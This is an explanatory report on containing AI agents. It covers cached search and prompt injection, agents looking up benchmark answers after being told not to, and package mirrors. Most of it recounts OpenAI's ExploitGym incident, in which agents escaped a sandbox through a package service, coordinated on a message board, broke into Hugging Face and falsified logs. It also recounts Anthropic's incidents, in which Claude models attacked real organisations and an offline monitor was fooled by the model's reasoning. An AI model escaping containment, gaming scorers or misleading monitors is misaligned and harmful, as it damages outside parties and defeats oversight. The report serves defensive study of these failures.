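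The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. It failed on 124 questions. They dropped another 137 because they couldn't download at least one of the pages, in some cases because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and looking for better pages where the evidence was incomplete, and 830 questions passed.

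A collection of only the right pages would have been too easy to search. The researchers therefore had another model break each question into about seven simpler ones, ran those through Google and added the pages that came back. The finished collection has 100,195 documents. On average, each question has about six pages of evidence and 76 distracting ones.

In the main test, each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) added scores for answering without search in the conference version of the paper. The table gives the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly. The last column gives each agent's average number of searches per question with the embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

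| Model | No search | BM25 | Embedding model | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 22 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 6 |
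| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 1 |
| Search-R1-32B | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 2 |

All ten agents did better with the embedding model, and several more than doubled their scores. Most of the commercial models also needed one to three fewer searches per question, which made them cheaper to run. These models are from 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. Very small models still do badly. In *CAFE* (2026), training raised the exact-match score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 4.4% to only 7.7%.

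### Missing pages or weak search?

The collection should contain all the evidence needed, because the students checked that the pages for each question were enough to answer it. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all those pages, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. When it had to find the pages itself with the embedding model, it answered 35.4% correctly. Failing to find the right text therefore lowered its score by about 58 percentage points, while misunderstanding the text lowered it by at most 6.5.

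Better tools recovered some of the 58 points. GPT-4.1 reached 43.6% when it could also open whole documents, and 47.1% in a separate test where a second model re-sorted the top 20 results before the agent saw them. An operator can make both improvements without opening an internet connection.

The loss from missing pages is harder to measure because Chen and colleagues removed the questions it would have affected. The 137 questions with pages they couldn't download were 12% of the 1,142 for which o3 had supplied evidence. If the same share of the final questions lost their evidence, and GPT-5 answered those only as often as it does without any search, its score with the embedding model would fall by 0.12 × (70.1 − 26.2), or about 5 points. Switching from the embedding model to BM25 lowers the score by 14 points. The 5-point estimate is rough, since an agent might still answer correctly with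 five of the six pages it needs, or distracting pages might mislead it into a wrong answer.

Other questions depend on live services that can't be saved as pages. BrowseComp has 42 questions that require distances from Google Maps. Chen and colleagues left these out because a saved map can't calculate a new route. They also warn that their collection is text and doesn't represent interactive pages, video or images well. An agent that depends on such sources would lose much more than 5 points.

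### Stored search compared with live search

In the one live-search result Chen and colleagues report, GPT-5 answered 59.9% of the questions with Google's search service, 4 points better than with BM25 on the stored pages and 10 points worse than with the embedding model. A stored collection can therefore match or beat the live web, at least when its builders already know the questions.

A company that builds a collection for its employees doesn't know what they will ask, so it would have to save far more pages, and the useful ones would be harder to find. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by adding general web pages until the collection had nearly 9.8 million documents. Qwen3-32B's score with the embedding model fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, although the collection still contained all the evidence. *CMASS* (2026) adapts questions from four benchmarks to ClimbMix, a collection of 553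 million documents built for other purposes. The search index is 559 gigabytes and fits on one ordinary disk, so storage alone shouldn't prevent a company from keeping a collection of this size.

Stored pages may be a greater disadvantage in training. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared several small research agents and found that those trained on stored or simulated pages consistently did worse than those trained with live search. But different groups built these agents in different ways, so live access may not explain the whole gap.

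### Cached search in Codex

Codex can search the web even when the commands it runs have no internet access, because the network rules for commands don't apply to its search tool. By default, the tool uses a cached index of web results that OpenAI maintains and doesn't fetch live pages. A user can switch to live search or turn the tool off. If the user gives Codex full access to the machine, search is live by default.

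OpenAI made cached search the default because it reduces exposure to prompt injection from arbitrary live pages. The configuration OpenAI published in May for its own use of Codex permits only cached search (OpenAI, 2026). For developers who build their own agents with OpenAI's Agents API, however, live search is the default and cached search is an option, according to the API's *Web search* guide.

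Cached pages can still contain planted instructions. An attacker can publish a page and wait for OpenAI to index it, and the model then reads the saved text as it would the live page. OpenAI tells users to treat both cached and live results as untrusted. Stored packages carry the same risk. OpenAI gives a library's README file as an example of where an attacker might hide instructions, and a stored copy of the library includes that file.

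The cache takes away some of an attacker's options. An attacker can't change a page while the agent is working and have the agent see the change at once. Private data in a web address should also be safer, because the request goes to OpenAI's index and not to the attacker's server. If the agent's commands also have no network access, an agent that follows a planted instruction may still damage the code, but it has far fewer ways to send anything out.

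Relying on stored copies hurts the user most when the task involves something new. If a new version of a library the river project uses came out yesterday, Codex may find only the old documentation and write code that no longer works. The user can paste in the release notes or turn on live search for that task.

### Looking up the answers

Researchers also cut live access because agents find benchmark answers online, as in several of the coding experiments described earlier, and research questions have the same problem. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions, had leaked on Hugging Face alone.

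In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) documented agents looking up answers after being told not to. Each of the benchmark's 200 tasks gives an agent a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. The programs are open source, so an agent with internet access can often work out which program it has and download the original code.

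The researchers first tried allowing internet access and penalising cheating afterwards. They ran four models this way and had nine AI judges, drawn from three model families, read the record of each run. A task counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 36% of tasks
- Claude Opus 4.6: 21%
- Gemini 3 Flash: 20%
- GPT-5 mini: 1%

For the three models with high rates, 79–95% of the flagged runs involved looking up source code. Some agents copied the project from GitHub, while others installed it through a package manager and read the installed code.

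The judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for those three models. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of libraries that the original program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. In another run, it read the program's public documentation online, and most judges said this wasn't cheating. The percentages are therefore uncertain, although copying the whole project after an instruction not to is hard to defend.

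Yang and colleagues concluded that they couldn't reliably police an open connection, so they blocked the internet completely. They also replaced each project's saved history and removed leftover files that might contain the source code. The prompt still lists the forbidden shortcuts, because agents might otherwise waste turns attempting them. None of the nine models tested offline fully solved a task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Blocking the internet may also have made honest work harder, because the original programs depend on a median of 10 outside libraries, which an offline agent can't download.

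*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) makes a similar trade-off in its coding tests. It bans web fetching, even though some bug reports link to pages or images that would help the agent understand the problem, on the grounds that leaked answers are the greater danger. Anthropic has also removed live internet access from some of its evaluations.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites findings that agents can keep looking for answers offline after the network is cut, and that prompts naming the forbidden sources reduce this. In one record it reproduces, an agent remembers that the public version of FFmpeg, a video program, contains a fix, tries to download the file, and finds that it has no network. This would appear in a log as a blocked request to GitHub, much like a request for an ordinary library.

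Copied answers do more lasting damage in training than in testing. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, points out that researchers can correct an inflated test score by tightening the environment, but have to retrain a model that was rewarded for finding published fixes.

A stored collection lets an agent search without finding the answers, but only if the copies were made before the answers were known. A search engine's date filter isn't reliable, because a page with an early publication date may have later additions. *OWE-Bench* tested this by having a model forecast the outcomes of 150 already settled questions from Polymarket, a betting site, as if they were still in the future. It scored the forecasts by their average squared error (the Brier score), on which always answering 50% gets 0.25. With only a date filter, the model beat the market price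 by 0.052, probably because it had read about the outcomes. With the stored copies, it did no better than the market.

An audit of 600 search sessions on these copies found 4 with material that was from after the cutoff or that the auditors couldn't date. The search ranking can also reveal later information, since it slightly favoured papers and packages that became well known only after the cutoff.

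### Package mirrors

Package mirrors apply the same idea to software, and the operator decides which versions of each library they contain.

The main benefit of a fixed mirror is repeatability. Suppose a team tests an agent on the river library in March and again in October. With the live registry, the October run may install a newer version of some other library that breaks the tests, making the agent appear to have got worse. A fixed mirror prevents this. Pinning, or naming the exact version to install, also helps, but only while the registry still offers that version.

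Someone must predict what agents will need, a drawback shared with Codex's setup phase. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested assistants in containers that had no network and only the basic tools for installing Python packages. Any installation that required another library failed. These failures didn't spoil the study, which was about whether the assistants chose to install something, but they would have spoiled most real work.

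Loading a fixed set of packages before the agent starts is often not enough. *Readie* (2026), which describes a way to start sandboxes faster, found that agents imported new packages after their first turn in 30.8% of the sessions it examined. A mirror of a whole registry would probably cover most such requests, but agents use several registries. For example, Davidovich and colleagues had to combine files from PyPI, GitHub and conda-forge, a collection of scientific packages, for the text-recognition task in Boundary-Bench. An available package can also be incompatible with the rest of the system. One of the team's solutions uses a ready-made version of fastText, a library for classifying text, and has to fetch a separate copy of Python to run it.

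*Arctic-SWE* describes training sandboxes that can connect only to the training system and to a package proxy that requires a login. Agents can install libraries through the proxy but have no direct access to GitHub, where they might find the published fix.

Whichever form the operator chooses needs regular maintenance. New projects require new packages and existing packages need security fixes, so a frozen copy goes out of date. If a public registry deletes a malicious version, a frozen mirror may keep supplying it until someone removes it there too. In a benchmark, the operator must also remove any package that contains the answer, as ProgramBench's agents showed.

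No published experiment seems to have measured how a mirror by itself affects success. Cursor's comparison limited agents to package registries, but it also removed the projects' saved history. A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks with the live registry and with the mirror, and count the failures caused by missing packages. A complete, current mirror would probably reduce success very little, with most of the loss coming from whatever its operator had left out.

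A mirror or package proxy is also a program that agents can reach and may try to exploit. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an evaluation environment through a package service that OpenAI had permitted.

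## OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation: a permitted package service became the way out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular vulnerability and must use it to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products. Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox.

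On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had escaped this sandbox and broken into Hugging Face. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, while some ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The one permitted service

The agents had no direct internet access. They were allowed to connect only to Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. When an agent requested a library, Artifactory supplied a stored copy or fetched the library from a public registry.

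Artifactory therefore had the internet connection that the agents lacked. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they shared Artifactory. An agent could see traces of what others had requested, and many agents used the same credentials.

### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began with blocked downloads much like those in Boundary-Bench. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files in Google Drive that it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to break into Artifactory to get them. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database file left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package service as a message board.

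By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI then missed or underestimated several signs of what was happening:

- Late May: an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the board was.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop.
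- 4 July: the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credentials and blocked the functions that agents had exploited. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. The new Artifactory still had an internet connection, and agents could still reach it.

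### From Artifactory to Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. Many ran on the research model, which had been in training while the first message board and the earlier internet access existed. They soon set up a new board. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

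Agents reasoned that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used the credentials and further unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production machines, gained administrator access to a cluster of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

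Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI system but does not name an operator. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about a different break-in, in which agents were taking over part of its own research infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack on its systems, and had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. OpenAI learned from this evidence on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

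### What METR found about scale and motive

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

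About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them. METR reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

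1. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified vulnerability.
2. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program.
3. Agents that had read the paper describing ExploitGym concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would reject a calculated one.
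4. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked.

They were wrong about the third point. OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check how an agent got the flag. An agent could have passed by submitting the number it had calculated, and the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had first described the agents as trying to steal the test solutions. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents already had their flags, and OpenAI's later analysis also describes agents continuing the attack because of what they thought the scorer would check. Removing the answers from everything an agent can reach, as ProgramBench tried to do, still leaves the agent a reason to break out if it also wants information about the test.

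Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In Boundary-Bench, persistence on such tasks mostly wasted money, but in OpenAI's evaluation, agents had much larger budgets and used them to look for a way out.

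Some agents recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A few others called the attack unethical and left the board.

METR's investigation has several weaknesses. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The records were so long that METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Sol had also taken part in the attack,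 and METR could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified some of the logged commands in about 7% of them, though every case METR found was a small, obvious test. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, because they depend less on an AI system's reading of long passages of reasoning. METR also selected records from agents that had used the board, so its data can't show how many others met the same obstacles and stopped.

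### Why a permitted service becomes part of the boundary

The outbound controls worked as intended on 9 July, but their protection depended on the security of Artifactory, the package service they permitted. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an analysis by the software development tools company GitLab, traces the mistake to how people usually write allowlists, which is by considering what data could leave through each entry. A package service on the company's own network looks safe by that standard, but it is also a program with its own flaws and internet connection. GitLab warns that an allowlist gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over".

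Unlike the mediator in the upload experiment, which leaked secrets while following its rules, Artifactory did something its operator had never permitted. Even a perfect list of approved packages would therefore not have prevented it.

GitLab published its analysis on 12 August and recommends four measures, which apply equally to automated build systems and rented sandboxes:

- Block any function of the package service that a program needs only for administration, since installers just download files.
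- Let the service itself connect only to the registries it supplies.
- Watch for traffic that doesn't look like package installation, such as long connections or large transfers outward.
- Protect every internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it were on the public internet.

These measures should reduce agents' usefulness only slightly, because an ordinary `pip install` would still work. But they are not complete protection. OpenAI had already blocked some functions and restricted the types of request after the July outage, and agents found another unknown flaw within days. Limiting the service's own connections would probably have helped more, but the service supplies packages from many sources and must be able to reach all of them.

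An operator could go further by loading a mirror in advance and then disconnecting it from the internet, though some packages would be missing. An agent that took over such a mirror would not gain internet access through it. Agents might still leave each other messages there or use it to attack other machines on the internal network, so each agent would ideally have its own read-only copy.

The break-out was less sudden than GitLab suggested when it said the agent escaped in about an hour. OpenAI's technical report, published two weeks later, shows that agents had been exploring Artifactory since the spring, so an operator who watched the service closely would have had weeks to notice.

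InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) lists unusual network requests and "repeated failures followed by alternative approaches" among the useful signals to monitor, but agents in Boundary-Bench often behaved this way when they needed an ordinary library. An alert for attempts to use a package service's administrative functions would produce far fewer false alarms.

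### Would better isolation have been enough?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, discusses the wider question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments about AI safety. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green compares the message board to the beginnings of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. A worm that spreads through agents would need text that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the text on. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, but instructions left in a shared package cache changed what other agents did.

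Green then asks readers to imagine email, Slack or shared documents in place of the package cache, and people's personal assistants in place of the training runs. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although Green knows of no case outside a test. This is a harder problem than a flaw in Artifactory, because an assistant that handles email has to read messages from other people and send replies. A network rule can stop the assistant from contacting an unfamiliar server, but a rule that blocked those messages to stop the injections from spreading would also make the assistant useless.

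The best reply is that OpenAI's isolation was poor, so its failure is little evidence of what good isolation can do. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, made this argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, two months before Green's essay. Ptacek thinks a freely available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped from most networks in the same way. On this view, people are surprised only because they expected OpenAI to have better sandboxes. Green's own account supports this argument, because it describes a team that saw the message board in May and did nothing, and a server that OpenAI rebuilt in July without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux system.

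The refused connection on 9 July also supports the reply, because the agent had full control of its virtual machine and still couldn't reach the internet directly. If Artifactory had been unable to reach the internet, the agents would have needed another route to Hugging Face. GitLab agrees that existing controls still work if people write their allowlists more carefully.

However, good isolation requires every layer to hold against an agent that can constantly look for new flaws. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which GPT-5.6-Cyber broke out of ordinary virtual machines often enough to convince the tester that such machines cannot contain a model like it. Green reports that in September, after OpenAI had started tightening its controls, the company paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had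 contacted an outside chatbot through another basic network service.

Better isolation is still a persuasive answer for an evaluation like ExploitGym. The operator knows the tasks beforehand and can put the necessary software inside the sandbox, so the agents need no connection to any shared service. Isolation is a much weaker answer for Green's example of personal assistants, because their job is to exchange messages with the outside world.

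### What OpenAI changed, and at what cost

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied all outbound network access to work in the affected research environment. It cut off Artifactory there and later removed it entirely. The longer-term arrangements in OpenAI's technical report are less absolute:

- Research systems may connect only to a short list of approved destinations.
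- High-risk work may not reach the internet either directly or through another service. If it needs web pages, it can use a cached service.
- Other work may use that service to fetch live pages only with case-by-case approval.
- Two independent layers enforce the network rules, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, with controls to keep a compromised program from changing them.
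- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any supporting service that agents can still reach.

OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it had not used on these evaluations. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Changing an agent's instructions and harness may also reduce the risk, without any change to the network. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and harness it uses in its products, the tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary tests. Clear instructions are easy to add and should probably accompany any restriction. They would not be enough by themselves in an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, because a single agent can find a way out and tell the rest.

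In its first disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that its strict new infrastructure controls came "at the cost of research velocity". By late August it had paused reinforcement learning, a type of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures, and the delay came from security repairs, alignment tests and staff reassignments as well as the network rules, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the loss of Artifactory caused.

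OpenAI has not reported whether its evaluations became less accurate. It lost some measurements because ExploitGym was unavailable and other cybersecurity tests needed new approval before they could resume. A stricter sandbox could also make a model look less capable than it is if the model fails because it lacks a package, as agents did in Boundary-Bench. Underestimating a model's dangerous abilities in this way could lead a company to release it with too few safeguards.

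## Anthropic's evaluations: from unnoticed internet access to none

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for models that had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. A partner's test environment had an open internet connection that neither company had noticed, so Claude hadn't needed to escape. Anthropic first put most of the blame on the connection and later gave the models more of the blame. In October, it turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

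### Four attacks on real organisations

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. Irregular, an outside partner, had built all the evaluations. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find hidden data. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where it could look. The models ran without the classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

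| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | Almost always assumed they were part of the exercise | It used up its tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied user data | Recognised a real company but assumed it was a permitted target | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
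| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI and used credentials leaked by a machine that installed it | Briefly considered that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for its target | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | It recognised a real company and stopped |

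PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. But one of these systems leaked credentials that let Claude into the company's live database. In July, Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 attack the most damaging, because Claude had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

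As in OpenAI's evaluation, agents looked elsewhere when they couldn't finish the task as intended. Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 unsuccessful attempts or other actions against its proper target before it found the real company. The research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

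### Searching 481 million records

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents. This rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks outsiders when it is online, because many of the runs may never have had a connection.

The search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while gathering records for METR.

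It then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude examine the 9.2 million records, about 2%, that passed the filter. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding the known cases again is reassuring, but a different kind of incident might be harder to recognise. The second stage also relied on Claude's judgement, and one of Anthropic's other AI monitors failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident. Checking beforehand whether the test machines could reach an outside address would have been far easier. Anthropic acknowledged in July that careful checks of every path to the internet would have helped expose the problem sooner.

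### From an operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. Claude had instructions to attack, and Anthropic had told it that nothing it could reach was real. The company was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models in its first account, had stopped on its own.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added two alignment problems to the operational one. By 9 September, Anthropic was calling them biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model continue) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

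The best evidence for the new view comes from resampling. Researchers take the record of an incident, change something in it, and run the model again from that point to see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this for the first three incidents:

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the package registry was real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of replays instead of 11%, but still acted in about 45% |
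| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated registry |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It stopped in none of the replays, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It stopped every time |
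| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It engaged with the company in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It engaged in about 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It never engaged |

The 5.5% figure undermines Anthropic's early optimism about the research model. The model stopped because it recognised a real company, but in most replays from the same point it continued for at least ten more actions, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

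Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. A notice about permission did make a difference, which suggests that a clear refusal can change what an agent does next. The agents in Boundary-Bench received only a 403 error with no explanation.

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, and they judged 79% of the pieces to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% as real.

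This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The other copies saw each piece of evidence without its context, which included Anthropic's false assurance about the internet, and they were asked directly whether it was real. A model that trusts its operator could reasonably interpret the evidence differently. Such trust is a weaker explanation for the resampling results, because Mythos 5 acted about as often when it acknowledged that the target might be real.

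Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so a reminder at the start of the prompt may have little effect by the end of such a run, while a network block stays equally effective throughout.

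Anthropic added an instruction that the research model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In replays that started soon after its target disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Offering this option early seems to do little harm, since the task could no longer succeed, but an agent might use it to abandon difficult tasks that it could finish.

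Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the models' internal activity but considers those results inconclusive. In resampling, some replays start after the model has already done harm, so the model may partly be continuing what is in the record. Other AI models classified most of the results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand.

METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. Its initial agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement gives METR records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. This is broader access than METR had for its first investigation at OpenAI, where OpenAI chose the period.

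### Simulated versions of the incidents

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated tests in which an AI auditor creates the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. One test uses a capture-the-flag task that can't be solved within its stated limits. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Another test uses ordinary software and data engineering tasks that an agent can't complete without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary.

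| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in the engineering test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst model in both tests, although Anthropic's own figures for the engineering test are higher for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox during engineering work, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. So a company can't assume that a model that respects one kind of boundary will respect another.

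The engineering test is closer to what users of Codex or Claude Code might encounter. Most tasks in Boundary-Bench still had a permitted solution, whereas in Anthropic's test the agent must either fail or cross the boundary, and several models often tried to cross it.

The percentages are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the auditor looks for ways to make the model misbehave. They are also harder to interpret because, in every capture-the-flag run with severe harm, the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Anthropic still finds the behavior worrying because a model can't always tell a simulation from the real world, as the original incidents showed.

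A third test imitated parts of OpenAI's incident. None of the production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports Anthropic's view that flawed training tasks can make a model more willing to attack other systems, although the simulation was much simpler than the real incident.

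### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Anthropic also ran several existing monitors on the records of the three incidents it studied in depth:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product classifiers for cyberattacks | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% | Would have denied 55% |
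| Offline monitor that reviews records afterwards | Missed it, flagging about 1% of actions | Would have caught it | Would have caught it, flagging about 50% of actions |

The product classifiers did best, but they would make a cybersecurity evaluation impossible because the task is to attack something. Auto mode has a similar problem. Its classifier's instructions permit intended capture-the-flag work, which may explain why it allowed most of the research model's attack.

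In a small number of replays, Anthropic also looked at what the models did after auto mode denied an action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often made a simple change and tried again, and auto mode blocked it again.

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. METR had a similar problem with the agents it used to read OpenAI's records.

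But without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the research model's attack, because the harm was hard to see from the model's actions alone and the model had described it in its reasoning. An operator would do better to check each run both with and without the reasoning, and examine the run if either check raises an alarm.

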